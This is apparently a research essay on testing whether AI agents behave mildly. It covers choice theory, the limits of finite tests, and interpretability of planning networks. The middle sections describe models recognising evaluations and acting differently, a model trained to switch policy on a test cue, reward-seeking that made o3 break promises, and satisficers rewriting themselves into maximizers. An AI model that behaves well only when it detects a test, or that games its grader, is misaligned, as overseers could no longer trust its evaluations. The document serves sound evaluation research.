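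Removing d from the menu of a, d and e changes the choice from a to e, so the agent must have considered d and preferred a to d. By the same reasoning, it prefers e to b. When it took d from a, b and d, it must therefore have overlooked a, so it would also take d from a menu of just b and d. But when it took b from b, d and e, it must have overlooked e, so it would take b from the menu of b and d. These two predictions contradict each other, so the theory cannot explain the record. Earlier methods would have accepted the record because they checked only the observed menus, and the menu of b and d was never offered.

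A record that passes this stricter test can be extended to the unseen menus in at least one way, and possibly in many. The purchasing agent's choices fit the ranking P, Q, W, and Z could go anywhere in that ranking. Suppose the tester also knows that the agent is a satisficer with a threshold of 0.95 and that it estimates Z's probability correctly. This rules out only the bottom position, because Z passes the threshold and W does not, and the agent may still choose Z over P.

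De Clippel and Rozen also point out that two theories may describe different ways of deciding but allow the same complete sets of choices. Choices alone can never distinguish such theories. Satisficing with a fixed search order and maximizing a strict ranking are one such pair. Adding Z to the tests can distinguish this satisficer from this rival, but whatever the agent chooses, some satisficer and some maximizer will both fit.

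Collecting a complete record is also hard. As de Clippel and Rozen note, ten options form 1,013 menus of two or more, and an eleventh adds 1,023. A tester who can assume that the agent has a fixed ranking needs only the 45 pairwise choices to predict every choice among ten options, and at most four more comparisons to place an eleventh. But the tester can't make those comparisons until the eleventh option is available.

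### Machines that change after the test

So far, each agent has always made the same choice from the same menu, but an agent with a memory might not. In 1956, Edward Moore proved that no finite experiment can identify a completely unknown machine. Moore's machines have a finite number of internal states, and each input makes the machine give an output and move to a state, possibly the same one.

To see why the result holds, suppose a tester gives a machine 1,000 inputs. A second machine could contain a copy of the first and a counter. It gives the same outputs as the first for 1,000 inputs and a different output on the next, so the test has the same result for both. A longer test would expose the second machine, but not one that counts past the end of that test.

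A counter needs states, so a tester who knows a limit on the machine's size can learn more. Suppose the machine has at most n states and the tester repeats one input n times. The machine must return to an earlier state during the test, and it then repeats the same loop as long as the input stays the same. So if it took P all n times, it will keep taking P.

For mixed inputs, the tester needs to be able to restart the machine. If the machine has at most n states, trying every input sequence of length 2n − 1 then determines its behavior on sequences of any length. Take two such machines and group their combined states by how they respond to sequences of length 1, then 2, and so on. If an increase in length splits no group, no further increase will. With at most 2n states, there can be at most 2n − 1 splits, so any difference between the machines shows up by that length.

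With two possible inputs and ten states, the tester must try 2^19 = 524,288 sequences, and each further state multiplies this number by four. A program with only 100 bits of memory can have about 10^30 states, so the method is practical only for very simple controllers. If the tester cannot restart the machine, an early input may also make some states permanently unreachable.

A limit on size doesn't help with plan Z. The method requires the tester to try every kind of input, and a menu containing Z is an input the tester never used. Even a machine with a single state, and so no memory, could respond to it in any way.

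### Predicting a maximizer in a new environment

Bellot and colleagues calculate how much more an observer can predict by making assumptions about what the agent wants and believes. They assume that the agent maximizes a utility the observer can measure, and that the observer has seen the results of every decision the agent can make. They also assume that the agent is "grounded", meaning that it predicts those results correctly in the environment where the observer watches it. The agent may still be wrong about what causes those results, and therefore about what will happen in other environments.

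Bellot and colleagues call an AI weakly predictable in a new environment if the observer can rule out at least one decision, and strongly predictable if the observer can rule out all but one. When the AI has only two options, the two terms mean the same thing.

In the medical example, the AI must choose between treatments A and B for patients whose blood pressure another drug holds at a certain level. In the original data, 40% of patients were already at that level. Treatment A succeeded for all of them and treatment B for half. Nobody has seen how the other 60% would respond at that level, so the AI may believe their success rate would be anything from 0% to 100%.

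| Treatment | Successes already observed at that level, as a share of all patients | Lowest success rate the AI could expect | Highest success rate the AI could expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

A's advantage over B could therefore be as low as 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4, and B's advantage over A could be as low as 0.2 − 1.0 = −0.8. Since both numbers are negative, the observer can't rule out either treatment.

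The general condition is simple if the AI knows nothing else about each patient and the treatments do not affect blood pressure. Let p be the share of patients already at the new level, and let a and b be the success rates of A and B among them. The observer can rule out B if and only if:

pa > pb + (1 − p)

The left side is the lowest success rate the AI could expect from A, and the right side is the highest it could expect from B. In the example, where a = 1 and b = 0.5, p must be above two-thirds. Because p must be above one-half whatever the success rates are, the observer can rule out a treatment only if most of the original patients resembled the new ones in this respect.

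Observing the AI in several environments can narrow the range. But Bellot and colleagues prove that no amount of data lets the observer rule out any decision if the observer and the AI know that something will change but not how. The range also widens if the AI's beliefs may be slightly wrong. When Bellot and colleagues let those beliefs differ from the true probabilities by up to 0.1 on a standard measure of distance, the bounds of −0.4 and −0.8 fell to −0.55 and −0.88. The bounds are −0.64 and −0.82 if the AI instead pursues its own measure of health, which has at least a 90% chance of counting a treatment as successful whenever the observer's measure does.

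All of these bounds assume a maximizer. Bellot and colleagues also consider an AI that only approximately maximizes. It reliably rejects an option only if another is better by more than a margin λ. Suppose 90% of the original patients were already at the new level, with the same success rates as before. The AI must then expect at least 0.9 from A and at most 0.55 from B, a difference of at least 0.35. An exact maximizer will never choose B, but an approximate one with λ = 0.4 might.

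A satisficer with a threshold of 0.4 will choose B if it examines B first, because B is sure to succeed for at least 45% of patients. If its threshold is above 0.55, B cannot meet it, and the satisficer will choose A. An observer who knows the threshold can therefore make some predictions, but one who doesn't know whether the agent is a maximizer or a satisficer, or what threshold it would use, cannot rule out either treatment.

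Plan Z is harder to predict than either treatment. Bellot and colleagues ask how an AI will choose among familiar decisions when circumstances change, and their observer has already seen what each decision does. Nobody has seen the purchasing agent take control of a supplier, so there are no results to calculate a bound from.

### When a satisficer accepts a maximizer

An agent that can edit its own program may also be able to turn itself into a maximizer, an option its tests may not have included. In *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, Armstrong argues that a satisficer may well take this option. Unless other agents punish it for being a maximizer, a maximizer achieves at least as much expected utility as a satisficer with the same goal, so if satisficing would reach the threshold, becoming a maximizer should too. For an agent that is good at improving itself, rewriting its program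 may also be easier than carrying out a complicated plan as a satisficer.

A commenter on the post gave an example in which becoming a maximizer is the only way to reach the threshold. Sally, a satisficer who wants an expected total of at least 9 paperclips, enters a game show that starts with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and if she turns those down, she gets 10. As a satisficer, Sally would accept the 9, so before the toss she expects ½ × 8 + ½ × 9 = 8.5 paperclips, which is below her threshold. As a maximizer, she would hold out for 10 and expect ½ × 8 + ½ × 10 = 9, so she turns herself into a maximizer before the toss.

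The example depends on how Sally works. If she could commit to a whole strategy before the toss, she could plan to refuse the 9 paperclips without rewriting herself, though in this game she would then act just like a maximizer. If she capped the value of each outcome at 9, she would expect 8.5 whether or not she rewrote herself, so she would have no reason to do it. Another commenter asked why a satisficer would rewrite itself if it already expected to reach its threshold. It would have no particular reason to do so or to avoid it, because both options meet the threshold. The post's title is therefore too strong as a general claim, but the risk remains. Preventing self-modification would not remove it, since the satisficer could build a separate maximizer that keeps running after the satisficer's own goal is met.

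Armstrong also argues that a satisficer's behavior among acceptable options is undefined. For example, an agent that needs an expected utility of 0.5 could get it by pressing a button that makes one paperclip. It could just press the button, or it could first send out another agent to turn the universe into cream cheese and then press the button. Both plans reach the threshold, and nothing in the definition of a satisficer favors the harmless one.

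Requiring that the agent's expected utility never fall below the threshold may not help. Armstrong replied to one such suggestion that the agent could blind itself or switch itself off once it reached the threshold, because no bad news could then lower its expectations.

A designer can complete the definition by specifying a search order. For the purchasing agent, the order W, P, Q determines every choice among those three plans, but Z still needs a place in the order. If the agent generates its own plans, its program determines that place, and the tester may not know how.

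### Failures that appear late

Some language models have stayed within limits for dozens of steps and then exceeded them without any new option or instruction. In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini simple tasks lasting 100 steps, with ten runs per model. In one task, the model chose how much to consume at each step to keep a level near a target, while random changes pushed the level up or down. The model earned one point for each unit it consumed, but if the level was more than ten units from the target, it lost ten points for each unit of the difference. Both models mostly succeeded at this task.

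The language models tested often failed when they had to control two independent levels at once. In one run, GPT-4o mini handled both well at first. From step 42 it began to consume too much of one resource, and by step 100 that level was 227 above its target of 100. In another run, it kept raising its consumption by five units at a time, and the level ended nearly 11,000 above the target. A 40-step test would have missed the first failure but caught the second, which was under way by step 8.

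At step 99 of the second run, GPT-4o mini consumed 325 units, which earned it 325 points but lost it more than 100,000 for the excess, so this behavior does not show that the models were secretly maximizing the reward. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest several explanations, including that models copy patterns in their own earlier actions, but do not claim to know the mechanism. For a tester, it matters that a model can respect a limit for 41 steps and then stop. Pihlakas and Kuriakose found that this happened even when the models' context windows, which hold the text a model can take into account, were far from full.

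Newer models did better in a related test but had a different weakness. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) told models to maximize profit for a simulated investment fund, while other messages urged them to reduce emissions instead. Over 30 steps, GPT-4o mini drifted from its assigned goal, but all the newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, kept to it with only minor fluctuations. The researchers then had the newer models take over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted. Several continued the drift, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to the assigned goal. The experiment did not test mildness, because the assigned goal was to maximize, but it shows that a model that passes a test with a clean history can still fail when it starts from another agent's mistakes.

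Results also vary widely in much longer runs. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on agents that work for long periods, discusses Vending-Bench, in which models run a simulated vending-machine business. A run can exceed 20 million tokens (words or pieces of words). Capable models make a profit in most runs, but every model goes off course in some runs and rarely recovers. As in the BioBlue tests, a full context window does not seem to explain these failures.

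An agent may fail late in a long run for reasons other than the run's length. *Benchmarking the Residual* (2026) points out that longer tasks may contain harder decisions, and that an agent's early actions can change the situation it faces later. The paper proposes testing the same agent on short stages that start from set checkpoints, then comparing its performance on the whole task with what those stages predict. In the BioBlue run that went wrong at step 42, the level was only one unit above its target just before the failure. The model had handled similar levels earlier, so the decision was probably no harder. Starting a fresh copy of the model from the same levels, without the history, would help check this.

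### What a run of clean trials shows

A tester can put a number on what a clean record shows. Suppose each trial has the same probability p of failure and the trials are independent. The probability of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

After n trials without a failure, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n, because a higher rate would have produced at least one failure at least 95% of the time. The approximation works for large n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

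Pihlakas and Kuriakose ran each model ten times. Even if a model had no failures in ten runs, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate would be about 26%. The limit falls to about 1% after 300 trials without a failure and about 0.3% after 1,000, which would still allow about 300 failures in 100,000 purchases. These limits hold only if the trials are independent. If an agent always makes the same choice from the same menu, offering it that menu 300 times provides no more evidence than offering it once.

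Researchers can sometimes forecast rare failures without observing one. Jones, Tong and colleagues (*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, 2025) estimated the probability that each test query would produce a harmful response, even when that probability was very small. The highest probabilities rose predictably as they added queries, so they could extrapolate to much larger sets of queries. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value.

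This method needs small but measurable probabilities to extrapolate from. The purchasing agent's rival never takes an extreme plan from a menu of W, P and Q, and always takes Z when it can. Testing it on W, P and Q would give a probability of exactly zero every time, with no sign that it would take Z. Jones and colleagues also assume that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution, so that each kind of query is as common in testing as in real use.

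The 3/n rule depends on the same assumption. Suppose Z is available on one day in 10,000, and the tester draws 3,000 days at random. There is a 74% chance that none of them includes Z. If the rival passes all 3,000 trials, the rule gives a limit of 0.1%, which is correct because the rival would take Z on only 0.01% of days. But if the company later gives the agent authority to sign exclusive contracts and Z becomes available every day, the rival will take it every day, and the 0.1% limit will no longer apply.

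A tester can allow for a limited change between testing and deployment. If no kind of situation is more than k times as common in deployment as in testing, the failure rate can be at most k times as high, so the limit becomes 3k/n. With 3,000 clean trials and k = 10, the limit is 1%. If a situation never occurred in testing but can occur in deployment, no value of k is large enough.

One way to make tests resemble deployment is to draw them from real use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took conversations between users and earlier OpenAI models and had a new model write the next response. Among kinds of misbehavior whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5 after release, they predicted the direction of the change correctly 84% of the time. For the kinds where they could compare this method with tests built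 from prompts that had caused trouble before, its predictions were correct 92% of the time, against 54% for those tests.

Their largest error for GPT-5.4 was on "calculator hacking", a form of reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how training scores a model). They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the actual rate was 35.2. Most of the error seems to have come from differences between the simulated environment and the real one rather than from changes in what users asked.

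Even a sample drawn from real use can miss a rare failure. If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, the chance of seeing it at least once in a sample of 1 million is about 10%. A larger sample would raise that chance, but old conversations may still miss risks that arise when a new model can do things its predecessors could not. The company that lets its purchasing agent sign exclusive contracts has the same problem, because the agent could not have chosen Z in any of the purchases on record.

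## Agents that can recognize a test

A purchasing agent may behave well in a test because it recognizes the test. Suppose all the company's test orders go to invented suppliers, and the agent can tell an invented supplier from a real one. Offered a menu of P and Z, it could take P when the supplier is invented and Z when the supplier is real. Adding Z to the tests would not expose this agent, though it can expose the rival maximizer.

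Researchers use the term "evaluation awareness" for an agent's ability to tell tests from real use. If an agent has this ability, the evidence is partly a product of the test, because the choice of test affects how the agent behaves as well as which behavior the tester sees.

### A theorem about recognizable tests

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, treats test recognition as a problem of identifiability. An evaluation regime is a testing procedure, such as a benchmark, that can produce only a finite set of histories of inputs and actions. An awareness signal is anything the agent observes that is correlated with being in that regime. The signal may be unreliable, and the agent need not intend to deceive. An agent counts as evaluation-aware if it has come to depend on some feature of test prompts by accident, or if it uses that feature to pursue different aims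 in and out of tests.

An agent's indistinguishability set contains every hypothesis about the agent that predicts the same test data. Santos-Grueiro's theorem gives conditions under which this set has more than one member. It assumes that the tester sees only the finite set of histories, and that some possible agents can respond to the awareness signal. It also assumes that two possible agents behave identically on all the tested histories, whatever signal the test gives, but differently on some untested ones. Under these assumptions, no test within the regime can tell the two agents apart.

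The proof writes out the probability that a test produces a particular history:

P(history) = Σ_c P(c) Π_i P(o_i | earlier steps) π(a_i | earlier steps, o_i, c)

Here c is the awareness signal, o_i is the tester's i-th input, a_i is the agent's i-th action, and π is the agent's policy. The signal and the inputs have the same probabilities for both agents, and by assumption so do the actions. Every history therefore has the same probability for both agents, so any score a tester computes from the histories has the same distribution for both.

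This proof never uses the assumption that agents can respond to the signal, so it still works with c removed. It also assumes that two agents match on every test, which supplies most of the conclusion and leaves only whether such pairs exist. Moore's argument about machines with a counter had already shown that they do for any finite test, so the theorem is mostly about finite testing.

Awareness of being tested makes a difference when testing could otherwise be complete. For example, a tester could check every case for a purchasing agent that will only ever face the seven menus that W, P and Q can form, and whose choice depends only on the menu. But if the agent's choice also depends on a signal that tests give, the tester sees each menu only with that signal present, and the agent may choose differently without it. Repeating the tests doesn't help, because every repetition gives the same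 signal.

Santos-Grueiro also gives an upper limit on how far behavior can differ between testing and deployment. Let I be the mutual information between what the agent observes and whether it is in a test. I is 0 if the observations reveal nothing about whether it is in a test and about 0.69 if they reveal it with certainty. If testing and deployment are equally likely beforehand, the probability of any action can differ between them by at most √(2I). If the agent's only clue is right 55% of the time, I is about 0.005 and the limit is 10 percentage points. If the clue is right 75% of the time, I is about 0.13 and the limit is 51 points.

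More realistic tests are therefore worth having even if they leave some clues that the agent is being tested. But the agent also observes the menu of plans, so if plans like Z appear often in tests and hardly ever in real use, being offered one is itself a clue.

In one simulation, two agents crossed a grid containing lava. The first always avoided the lava, while the second avoided it only where guardrails were visible and otherwise took a risky shortcut. Every test layout had guardrails, but only half of the deployment layouts did. The first agent failed in 0.009% of test runs and the second in 0.008%. In deployment, the first failed in 0.024% of runs and the second in 48%.

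Santos-Grueiro then trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, to give one label when told that it was being evaluated and another when told that it was deployed. On new prompts, it always gave the right label if these instructions used the wording from training. When Santos-Grueiro reworded them, the model usually gave no valid label and almost never gave the one for deployment. It seems to have learned to respond to particular words rather than to the idea of being tested.

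The demonstration used harmless labels and deliberately trained the model to switch between policies. It shows that such a model can switch, but not that ordinary training would teach it to. Santos-Grueiro argues that because about 1,500 examples were enough, we can't count on training to favor simpler policies that ignore the signal. But those examples rewarded switching directly, so they are weak evidence about training that doesn't reward it.

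### How often models recognize tests

Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, asked twelve language models to sort 746 records of AI use into tests and real use. They scored each model by the probability that it would rate a random test as more test-like than a random real case, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest models tested from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each scored higher than the same company's other models.

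Li and colleagues treat these scores as an upper limit on what models notice unprompted, since a model that can't recognize a test when asked is unlikely to do so without being asked. This assumes that the models answer honestly, which the study did not check. The records of real use came from public sources and may not resemble any company's traffic.

Every model rated real conversations with Claude as more realistic than real conversations with GPT or Gemini models. The difference barely shrank when Li and colleagues had another model rewrite up to nine of the last messages. Williams and colleagues' method of having a new model continue old conversations may therefore leave clues in the older messages.

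Models' responses show awareness of being tested much less often than they could. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) gave six open-weight models 1,000 prompts from an honesty benchmark and collected three responses to each. All six models distinguished test prompts from real ones internally, but at least 93.9% of each model's responses showed no sign of this awareness.

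Some frontier models mention being tested far more often. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes results from Apollo Research, an outside testing organization. Apollo found stated awareness of being tested in 41.1% of Astra's samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning setting. At Astra's highest setting, the rate was 50.6%. The rate depends heavily on the test. When OpenAI simulated its own staff's coding tasks, Astra's reasoning showed awareness in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The rate in the original, real conversations was 0.76%, presumably from false alarms.

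### Whether recognition changes behavior

A model that recognizes a test may still behave as it would anywhere else, but an experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 provides the most direct evidence that awareness can change a model's behavior. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that when Anthropic suppressed the model's stated awareness, the model in some cases became more likely to misbehave in scenarios designed to tempt it. Fortune's *‘I think you’re testing me’* (2025) reports that Apollo could not rule out that awareness partly caused the same model's low rates of deception.

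Testers have sometimes decided that a model's awareness of being tested made their results unusable. Anthropic withheld the full results of one set of tests on Claude Haiku 4.5 because the model had often remarked that it was being tested, and Anthropic did not trust its behavior to be representative (quoted in Willison, 2025). Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment for a similar reason.

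Other findings suggest a smaller effect. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being evaluated significantly more often than earlier models, but that this awareness had so far affected its behavior only modestly. In OpenAI's simulation of 54,218 coding tasks, a monitor flagged serious misbehavior 34 times for Astra and 73 times for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's advantage did not shrink in tasks where neither model mentioned being tested, as it should have if Astra had done better only because it noticed the simulation. Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags in those tasks.

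That comparison can't rule out awareness that the models never mentioned. OpenAI also showed an AI judge pairs of records, one real and one simulated, and asked it to pick the real one. The judge chose the simulated record 42.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if the two were indistinguishable.

Apollo was more cautious about its own tests. In one of them, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo still concluded that low rates of misbehavior were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment, given Astra's awareness of being tested and a testing period of only three days.

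Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. The UK AI Security Institute found that Astra attacked targets outside its assigned scope in some simulated security exercises. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and the institute did not yet know how much this influenced its actions. A model that attacks only targets it correctly believes to be simulated would be less dangerous than such a test suggests. Likewise, an agent might choose an extreme plan in a test because it knows the plan will have no real consequences.

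### Teaching a model conflicting beliefs

A tester can sometimes tell two motives apart by changing what the agent believes instead of what it is offered. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) did this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* to find out whether a model serves its users and developers or its grader, the automated process that scores its outputs. Both motives lead to the same behavior as long as the grader rewards what people want.

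In one experiment, researchers trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred one style of code and users preferred another. The other copy's documents reversed the two preferences. Both copies then did the same coding tasks, with no mention of anyone's preferences. If each copy tends to use the style that the grader preferred in its documents, the model is sensitive to what it thinks the grader rewards.

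Several details of the design matter for other experiments of this kind:

- The documents described what people and graders wanted, never how AI models behaved, because a model might simply have imitated the behavior.
- The beliefs came from training because a model that read an odd preference in its prompt might have disbelieved it or taken it as a sign of a test.
- Each copy learned two opposing preferences. In early trials with only one, models inferred that everyone else wanted the same thing, so a model that adopted the grader's style might have been trying to please users.

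Højmark and colleagues first tried the method on three models they had trained to please a known party (the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership). The method identified the right party in most cases, but the model trained to please users leaned slightly toward the grader on three of four sets of tasks.

They then studied four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of a capabilities-focused training run that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the later versions sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented EU law. This increase was clear on some sets of tasks and uncertain on others. The models' choices changed much less in conflicts that did not involve the grader.

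Another experiment made honesty conflict with finishing a task. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could then finish the task only by using it.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded finishing and leadership wanted honesty | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded honesty and leadership wanted the task finished |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
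| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version's honesty depended mostly on what it believed the grader would reward. It would have appeared more honest than the early version in an ordinary test where the grader rewarded honesty.

These results come from a single training run and mostly from short programming tasks. Training on the documents may have changed the models in unintended ways, and in complex tasks the models did not always recall what they had learned. Højmark and colleagues needed many attempts to get the method working, so a failure to find an effect in a new model may be due to the setup. More capable models might also notice that someone has implanted a belief.

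### A version for mildness

Højmark and colleagues expect the method to work for other dispositions that awareness makes hard to measure. To test mildness, researchers would vary whether the agent believes an extreme plan carries a penalty. Both copies of a purchasing agent would learn that Z is available and succeeds with probability 0.9999. One would learn that taking Z brings a penalty of 0.05, and the other that it brings none. Both would also learn that the company prefers modest plans, so that neither could mistake the absence of a penalty for permission.

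The table shows what different agents would choose from the menu of P and Z, where P succeeds with probability 0.97.

| Agent | Believes Z brings a penalty | Believes Z brings no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Satisficer that examines P first | P | P |
| Satisficer that examines Z first and ignores penalties | Z | Z |
| Rival that maximizes success minus cost | P | Z |
| Maximizer that caps success at 0.95 and breaks ties in favor of P | P | P |
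| Maximizer with its own aversion to Z, worth 0.04 | P | P |
| Maximizer of the company's approval | P | P |
| Any agent that disbelieves the documents and expects a large penalty for Z | P | P |

The experiment would expose the rival, whose restraint depends entirely on the penalty, and a satisficer willing to take Z. But three maximizers would still behave like the satisficer that examines P first, and so could a satisficer or maximizer that disbelieved the documents.

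Further variations could expose some of these. If both copies believed that P's chance of success was only 0.955, still above the satisficer's threshold, then without a penalty the maximizer with an aversion to Z would score Z at 0.9599 and switch to it. But no plan can beat an acceptable one by more than 0.05, so a maximizer with a larger aversion would never switch to Z while P was acceptable. It might still choose another extreme plan to which it had no aversion. The maximizer of approval would reveal itself if it read in the documents that the company now wanted the highest possible chance of success, unless a satisficer would also adopt that as its new standard.

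The maximizer with the cap is harder to detect because it behaves like the satisficer whatever the two agents believe about the plans' chances of success. If it also ignores penalties, as the satisficer does, changing the agents' beliefs about penalties cannot distinguish them either.

If the agent is mild, both copies will take P, but they could also both take P because they failed to absorb their documents. The worrying result in the o3 experiment, a difference between the two copies, was easier to interpret because such a failure would tend to hide a difference. A tester could check for the failure by teaching another copy that P's chance of success has fallen to 0.90 and offering it P and Q. If that copy switches to Q, it has absorbed at least one belief from its documents and acted on it, which makes it more likely that the others absorbed theirs. The maximizer with the cap would also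 pass this check.

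## Evidence from inside the agent

A maximizer that caps each plan's probability of success at 0.95 makes the same choices as the purchasing agent, so no test that records only choices can distinguish them. But the two agents may take different steps to reach a choice. The purchasing agent, a satisficer, stops at the first acceptable plan, while the maximizer may compare every available plan. A tester who can observe these steps may be able to tell the agents apart.

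The economists Caplin, Dean and Martin asked students to choose among 10, 20 or 40 sums of money, each written out in words as a string of additions and subtractions. Students who made only a final choice missed the largest sum almost 38% of the time. They might have stopped at a sum they considered good enough, or looked at every sum and miscalculated.

In another version, 76 students could change their selection at any time, and the experimenters paid them according to what they had selected at a random moment, revealed only after the round. Students therefore had a reason to keep the best sum they had found so far selected. When they changed their selection, they almost always switched to a higher sum, which fits a search through one option at a time but not the large calculation errors needed to explain the missed sums. At each level of difficulty, most students stopped early if and only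 if they had found a sum above some fixed value.

Dean's maximizer, which searches until another look is no longer worth the effort, would have lowered its standard as time passed, because later selections were less likely to count. Caplin and colleagues found no evidence that the students did this. However, recording selections during the search led students to miss the largest sum more often, at every level of difficulty, than those who made only a final choice. The method also didn't record sums that a student examined but never selected.

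### What to look for in an AI agent

If the agent is software, a tester can record its computation. The table shows what to look for in the satisficer, the maximizer that caps the probability of success, and the rival, which caps the value of each outcome and subtracts the plan's cost.

| Internal sign | Satisficer | Maximizer that caps the probability | Rival that caps each outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
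| When the search ends | At the first plan that reaches 0.95 | After the last plan, or at the first that reaches the cap | After the last plan, or when more search costs more than it should gain |
| Ranking of P and Q | None | A tie at 0.95 | P scores 0.97 and Q scores 0.94 |
| Extra computation if a better plan follows P | None | One more evaluation, unless the search stops at the cap | One more evaluation, and a switch if the new plan scores higher |

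A stopping rule is not enough to identify a satisficer, because Dean's maximizer also has one. The tester should also check whether the rule's threshold rises when search takes fewer resources, as it does for that maximizer.

The satisficer has to calculate P's probability before comparing it with 0.95, so finding the figure 0.97 inside the agent doesn't show that it ranks plans. The tester needs to know whether differences between acceptable plans affect the choice. To find out, the tester can change the agent's internal figure for Q's cost from 0.05 to zero. The rival then scores Q at 0.99 and switches from P to Q, but the satisficer still takes P.

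To test whether computation grows, the tester could put one, ten or a hundred better plans after P on the menu. A maximizer that compares every plan does more work as the menu grows, while the satisficer does the same amount. A language model complicates this test because it processes its whole prompt, including plans it may never evaluate. Some other networks do a fixed amount of computation at every step, so ending a search early saves no time.

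A maximizer that stops at the first plan to reach the cap shows the same signs as the satisficer, but it would also treat plan Z the same way. Recognizing the rival is more important for safety.

### Search in trained networks

Nobody writes the algorithm that a trained neural network uses, so researchers have to find out whether it searches at all. In 2024, Jenner and colleagues found evidence of look-ahead in a chess-playing network. Bush, Chung and colleagues point out in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) that Jenner's team did not examine a wider capacity to plan.

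Bush and colleagues studied a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares but cannot pull them, so one bad push can make a puzzle unsolvable. Training gave the network no explicit model of what its moves would do. Bush and colleagues count an agent as planning if it forms sequences of possible actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on the result.

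Bush and colleagues first used linear probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a fact from a network's activations (the numbers it computes along the way). For each square, the probes predicted whether the agent would later push a box off it, and in which direction. These probes did far better than probes given only the board. The predicted pushes usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. When the researchers made the agent wait five steps before moving, the routes it represented became more accurate, as we would expect if the agent was still searching.

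A probe can detect information that the network never uses, so Bush and colleagues also altered the activations. They built 400 levels that each had a short and a long route. The agent could walk either route in 200 of them and push a box along either route in the other 200. It normally took the short route. The researchers then added the probes' patterns to the activations to mark the short route as one the agent would never take and to direct the agent toward the long one.

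| Intervention | Success rate, depending on the layer | Success rate with random patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Make the agent walk the long route | 90.1–98.8% | 27.8–33.7% |
| Make the agent push the box along the long route | 56.2–80.6% | 4.1–31.5% |

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of the algorithm in a network of the same design. The network stores its plan in "path channels", grids of activations that each stand for a direction. A high value on a square in a "right" channel means that a box there will go right. When they erased what the 59 path channels had stored from earlier steps, the solve rate fell by 57.6%. It fell by 10.5% when they did the same to the other 37 channels, and by 41.3% when they did it to 37 path channels chosen at random.

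The network builds routes forward from boxes and backward from targets. Obstacles produce negative values that travel back along a route and erase it. If a box has two competing routes, the one with the stronger activation suppresses the other.

The network's training reward subtracted 0.1 for every step, so a maximizer of that reward would rank otherwise equal routes by length. But the path channels don't represent length. The network usually takes the shorter route because that route connects to the target first, and Taufeeque and colleagues used this fact to make it take the longer of two routes. An observer who saw only the network's moves could easily conclude that it compares lengths. A satisficer with a fixed search order gives the same misleading impression of ranking its options.

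However, the network is not a clear case of satisficing, because it compares the strengths of competing routes and its stopping signals mark targets and walls rather than a "good enough" standard. Both teams also studied small networks whose internal grids match the game board, which makes their plans unusually easy to read. Taufeeque and colleagues found the main mechanisms in four other trained networks, but could not interpret 21 of the original network's 96 channels. Bush and colleagues leave open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

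### Changing the threshold

The most decisive experiment would be to find the variable that holds the agent's threshold, change it, and check whether the length of the search and the choice both change as predicted. The tester could first give the agent different standards, such as 90% or 95%, and train a probe to read the standard from its activations. Some examples should have the same menu and the same choice under different standards. Otherwise, the probe might learn to read the choice instead.

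The table shows what should happen with the menu of W, P and Q, whose probabilities of success are 0.60, 0.97 and 0.99. It compares the satisficer with a maximizer that caps the probability of success and always examines the whole menu.

| Threshold or cap | Satisficer examines | Maximizer examines | Both choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | W | W, P, Q | W |
| 0.95 | W, P | W, P, Q | P |
| 0.98 | W, P, Q | W, P, Q | Q |
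| 0.995 | W, P, Q | W, P, Q | Q |

The agents make the same choice at every setting, so a tester who looks only at choices can't distinguish them, even by intervening on the right variable. The tester can distinguish them by the number of plans each one examines. The rival has no threshold. Changing its figure for Q's cost could change its choice, but it would still examine all three plans.

As a control, the tester could make changes of the same size in random directions, as Bush and colleagues did. The choice of variable to change also matters. When Taufeeque and colleagues edited the channels for the agent's own movement, the agent made the intended move 53.2% of the time, compared with 20.7% when edits were made using earlier probes. They explain that the probes had also picked up channels that were only correlated with the plan.

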